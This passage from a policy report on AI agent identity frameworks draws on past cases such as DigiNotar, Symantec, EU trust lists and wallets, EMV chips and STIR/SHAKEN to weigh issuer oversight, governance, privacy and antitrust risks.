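In July 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, created more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's websites. Google wasn't a DigiNotar customer, but browsers accepted the certificate because any authority on their trusted list could vouch for any site. Somebody used it against people at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in that month but didn't warn the public. An Iranian Gmail user raised the alarm in late August.

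Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government depended on those certificates, so Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week to give officials time to replace them.

Removing a large authority took much longer. In March 2017, Google's engineers announced that Symantec had failed to ensure that at least 30,000 certificates were issued properly. Symantec disputed this and put the number at 127. Its certificates had made up about 30% of those in use in 2015, so rejecting them all at once would have broken a large part of the web. Chrome phased them out instead, and Symantec had sold its certificate business by the time this finished in October 2018, 19 months after the announcement.

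Browser makers have since found gentler methods. In 2024, Google decided to stop accepting new certificates from another authority, Entrust, but to keep accepting existing ones until they expired. Since 2018, Chrome has also rejected new certificates that don't appear in public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they didn't request. An agent framework could use both methods, although a public log of travellers' credentials would have to hide the travellers' names.

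Browser makers could be strict with certificate authorities partly because they didn't depend on fees from them, unlike certifiers whose applicants pay them. An agent framework also needs someone to judge issuers without depending on their fees. A booking site that loses money when an issuer is careless would judge issuers better than a company that sells them membership.

### Europe's trusted lists and wallets

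Each EU country publishes a signed list of the companies it has approved to issue the highest grade of electronic signature, and the European Commission publishes a list of those lists. Software in Portugal can therefore check a signature from an Estonian issuer. The law gives such a signature the same effect as a handwritten one in every member state. If a customer suffers a loss, the approved issuer has to prove that it wasn't at fault.

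Login systems have been less successful. Since 2018, public bodies that require a secure electronic login have had to accept other countries' systems if those countries have notified them to the European Commission. Private companies had no such duty. Notification was voluntary, and by 2021 only 14 countries had notified a system. Only 14% of important public service providers accepted logins from abroad. The legal duty achieved little while many countries had not notified a system and many offices had no working connection.

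Under a 2024 change to EU law, each member country has until the end of 2026 to offer people a digital identity wallet, an app for proving facts about themselves. About a year later, larger companies in fields such as banking and transport will have to accept the wallet wherever a law or contract requires them to use strong authentication. The traveller's bank will almost certainly have to accept it, but an airline that sells tickets to anyone with a card may not have to. The wallet belongs to a person or organisation, not an agent, but the traveller could use it to sign their instructions to the agent.

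The same law requires browsers to recognise website certificates from issuers that EU governments approve. Hundreds of security researchers objected that this could stop browser makers from removing another compromised issuer like DigiNotar. The final text lets browser makers take precautions if they have well-founded security concerns and notify the authorities. A duty to accept agents' credentials would need the same exception.

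### The common chip standard

A card from Vienna works in a terminal in Singapore because the card industry agreed on one design for chips. Europay, Mastercard and Visa began developing it in the 1990s. Six card networks now own EMVCo, which approves products after laboratories test them. The old magnetic stripe gave every terminal the same data, so a thief who copied it could make a working card, but a chip computes a new code for each payment.

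American shops had little reason to buy chip-card terminals while banks paid for most counterfeit-card fraud. In October 2015, the card networks moved that cost to whichever party hadn't adopted chips, usually a shop with an old terminal. By December 2018, according to Visa, losses from counterfeit cards had fallen by 76% at merchants that had upgraded.

Andrew Shikiar of the FIDO Alliance, arguing for open standards on the World Economic Forum's website, writes that US card fraud had topped $16 billion by 2014. That looks like the worldwide figure, which the trade newsletter Nilson Report put at $16.3 billion, with slightly less than half of it in the United States. American losses were still large enough to justify the change.

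The chip standard shows how well financial incentives can work, but chips don't protect card numbers that people type into websites, and much of the fraud moved online. If an agent framework protected only purchases, criminals might similarly move to bookings that require no payment, like the 1,500 abandoned reservations. Financial incentives also work best when the cause of a loss is clear. A bank can tell whether a terminal read a chip, but it can't always tell whether an agent misunderstood a request like "somewhere warm in May".

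### Signed calls

American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to sign a caller's number. The company where the call starts chooses one of three levels. At level A, it vouches for both the customer and the customer's right to use the number. At level B, it vouches only for the customer, and at level C, it vouches only for where the call entered its network. The recipient's company can check the signature but has to trust the caller's company about the level.

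In January 2024, phone calls in New Hampshire played a fake recording of President Biden's voice telling people not to vote in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom signed nearly 4,000 of these calls at level A because it relied on a business customer's assurances. The signatures were technically valid, but the number belonged to somebody else. Lingo later paid $1 million to settle the case.

The system hasn't noticeably reduced the total number of automated calls. YouMail, which sells software to block them, estimated that there were 50.5 billion in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024, although these figures include legitimate calls such as appointment reminders. Part of the reason is that some older equipment can't carry signatures. TransNexus, which sells signing software, found that only about 40% of calls in 2024 still had a signature when they arrived. But replacing that equipment would not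 have stopped the calls that Lingo signed.

An agent framework could easily make the mistake of letting an issuer sign a deployer's own declaration that its agent is "trusted". A dishonest deployer would then get the same credential as an honest one. The issuer should have to state which checks it made itself, and face a financial penalty if it claims a check it skipped.

### The groups working on this for agents

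The US government began its effort in February with NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It has three parts: voluntary guidelines to support industry standards, work with developers of open protocols, and research into agent identity and security. Its aims include "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which will probably discourage Chinese regulators from adopting the results. The initiative has produced a concept paper and two posts on agent identity. In November, Galluzzo described the demonstration project as still planned. It will at first cover only agents inside organisations.

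The Linux Foundation has delivered more that developers can use. Its Agentic AI Foundation began with MCP and two other projects in 2025 and added A2A in August 2026. On 10 November, the Linux Foundation took in the Agent Name Service, which started as an individual draft at the IETF. The specification now consists of seven documents and has the support of eleven organisations. It ties an agent's name to a web address, uses the certificates that websites already have, and records changes in public logs. Another Linux Foundation directory project already supports the names.

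A Singapore airline could therefore check which web address a hotel's agent is linked to, but not whether a private traveller had authorised the purchase or who would pay for a mistake.

In August, the Linux Foundation welcomed TRACE, an open specification for evidence about how AI software ran. Its supporters include AMD, Intel and Microsoft. Secure hardware signs the evidence, so one company could check a record from another company's servers. This could help a certifier confirm that the agent in use is the one it tested, but it can't show whether the agent made the right choices.

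The OpenID Foundation has the most experience with checking whether different companies' login software works together. Burt (2026) reported in August that it has opened conformance testing for the protocols for issuing and verifying digital IDs. Passing shows that software follows the protocol, but not that its operator checks people's identities properly. In its March reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between what people expect of identity systems for agents and what companies have built.

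The ITU session called for a decentralised register with "agent cards" that securely describe an agent's abilities and origin, but this proposal is not a specification that an airline could implement.

Smaller groups are also working on this. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced a new name, KYA-OS, for an existing framework that is meant to work across agent protocols. KYA stands for "Know Your Agent", after the "know your customer" checks at banks. If each of these groups built its own list of trusted issuers, an airline would again have to decide which lists to trust.

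None of these efforts yet offers a complete framework. They have mostly produced formats and ways to check signatures, which engineers can agree on among themselves. But deciding who pays for a bad ticket requires companies to accept costs they now leave to others.

### Have governments converged on agent identity?

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus cites documents from four places and finds that governance frameworks are "increasingly converging" on agent identity as a basic requirement.

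| Place | What the document does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Article 13 of the AI Act makes providers explain a high-risk system's abilities and limits to deployers | It doesn't require an agent to have an identifier, and the flight agent isn't high-risk |
| Singapore | The agent framework tells organisations to track each agent and establish who is accountable for it | It is voluntary |
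| United States | NIST's concept paper asks how identity standards could apply to agents | It sets no requirements |
| China | The Implementation Opinions plan a platform for looking up an agent's developer, abilities and certification | The authorities only intend to explore it |

The claim is fair if it means that officials in these places want to know who is responsible for an agent. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus, including employees of American and Chinese companies, so the agreement among experts is some evidence for the claim. But Article 13 is weak evidence for agreement on identity, because a provider could comply with it by writing a good manual.

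The documents also differ on what an identity code should identify. China wants a code for each agent, while Estonia's proposed code would link an agent's actions to a particular person. None of the four documents requires an airline to accept an agent credential issued in another country.

Even a single government may lack a common system for identifying AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified way of establishing an agent's identity. One agency may therefore not recognize an agent that another has approved.

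The companion report also counts identity services from Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud as signs of convergence. Google ties an agent's credentials to an approved computing environment so that a thief can't use them elsewhere. That is good security, but two cloud companies can each identify their own agents well without accepting each other's credentials.

### Objections and safeguards

A common framework gives power to the people who write its rules, and large companies can afford to send staff to every meeting. *Reflections on AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe 2026* (Caballero, 2026) describes a September conference on agents and MCP as a trade show with mostly sponsored content on its main stage. Smaller groups will find it harder to be heard, although sponsors who pay for a stage don't necessarily control a protocol.

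Voting rules help somewhat. In the forum that writes rules for website certificates, a proposal needs the support of two thirds of the voting authorities and more than half of the voting browser makers. An agent framework could similarly let relying parties, small developers and consumer groups block proposals. But after the forum rejected a proposal in 2019 to shorten the life of certificates, Apple imposed a similar limit the next year. Because a company that controls access can ignore a vote, developers also need a right of appeal to someone outside the industry.

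A shared framework could cost small developers less than today's separate checks. If twelve platforms accepted the same €2,000 enrolment, a start-up with 100 customers would pay €20 per customer instead of €240. Small websites have been able to get free certificates since 2015, when the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing them. It could do so because a computer can check automatically who controls a web address. Testing an agent with thousands of purchases costs more, so a framework should require such tests only for risky actions and let any agent search for fares without them. A common fund could pay for small developers' tests.

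A framework can also fail everywhere at once. If one issuer serves 60% of agents, nobody can remove it quickly, as happened with Symantec. Agents that do important work could hold a spare credential from another issuer. Airlines could keep a recent copy of the trusted list in case the publisher's service fails. Spare credentials give thieves another target, so they probably make more sense for a hospital's agent than for one that buys a single flight.

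The surveillance objection is harder to answer because a credential that works everywhere can also identify its owner everywhere. Flanagan asks why people want to identify agents at all, and often they don't need to. An airline needs a passenger's name to issue a ticket but not to show a fare. A framework could give an agent a different identifier at each site and ban issuers from recording where people use their credentials.

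The EU's wallet law includes both kinds of protection and also requires companies to register and declare which data they intend to request from wallet users. An airline that asked for someone's medical records would have to explain why it needed them before it got them. These rules limit what companies can learn, but they need a regulator to enforce them, and they do little for people who mainly fear the government.

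Competitors that set common rules also risk breaking antitrust law. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential safety code and vote at its annual meeting to keep a rival plastic product out of the code. The plastic product lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel producer in the case was not immune from antitrust liability for this.

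The card networks' change to chips also led to a lawsuit, in which merchants accused Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover of illegally agreeing to shift fraud losses to merchants on the same day. The networks denied wrongdoing and later settled for a total of more than $200 million. Coordinating on losses did much to spread the chip standard, but it is also one of the riskiest things for competitors to arrange in private.

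European competition guidelines treat a standard as generally harmless if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is open, nobody has to use the standard, and everyone can get access to it on fair terms. An agent framework could meet these conditions and publish its reasons for rejecting an issuer or agent. It should also keep companies that sell agents out of decisions about their rivals' applications. If the framework needs a common rule on losses, a regulator could set it after a public consultation so that competitors don't have to agree on it.
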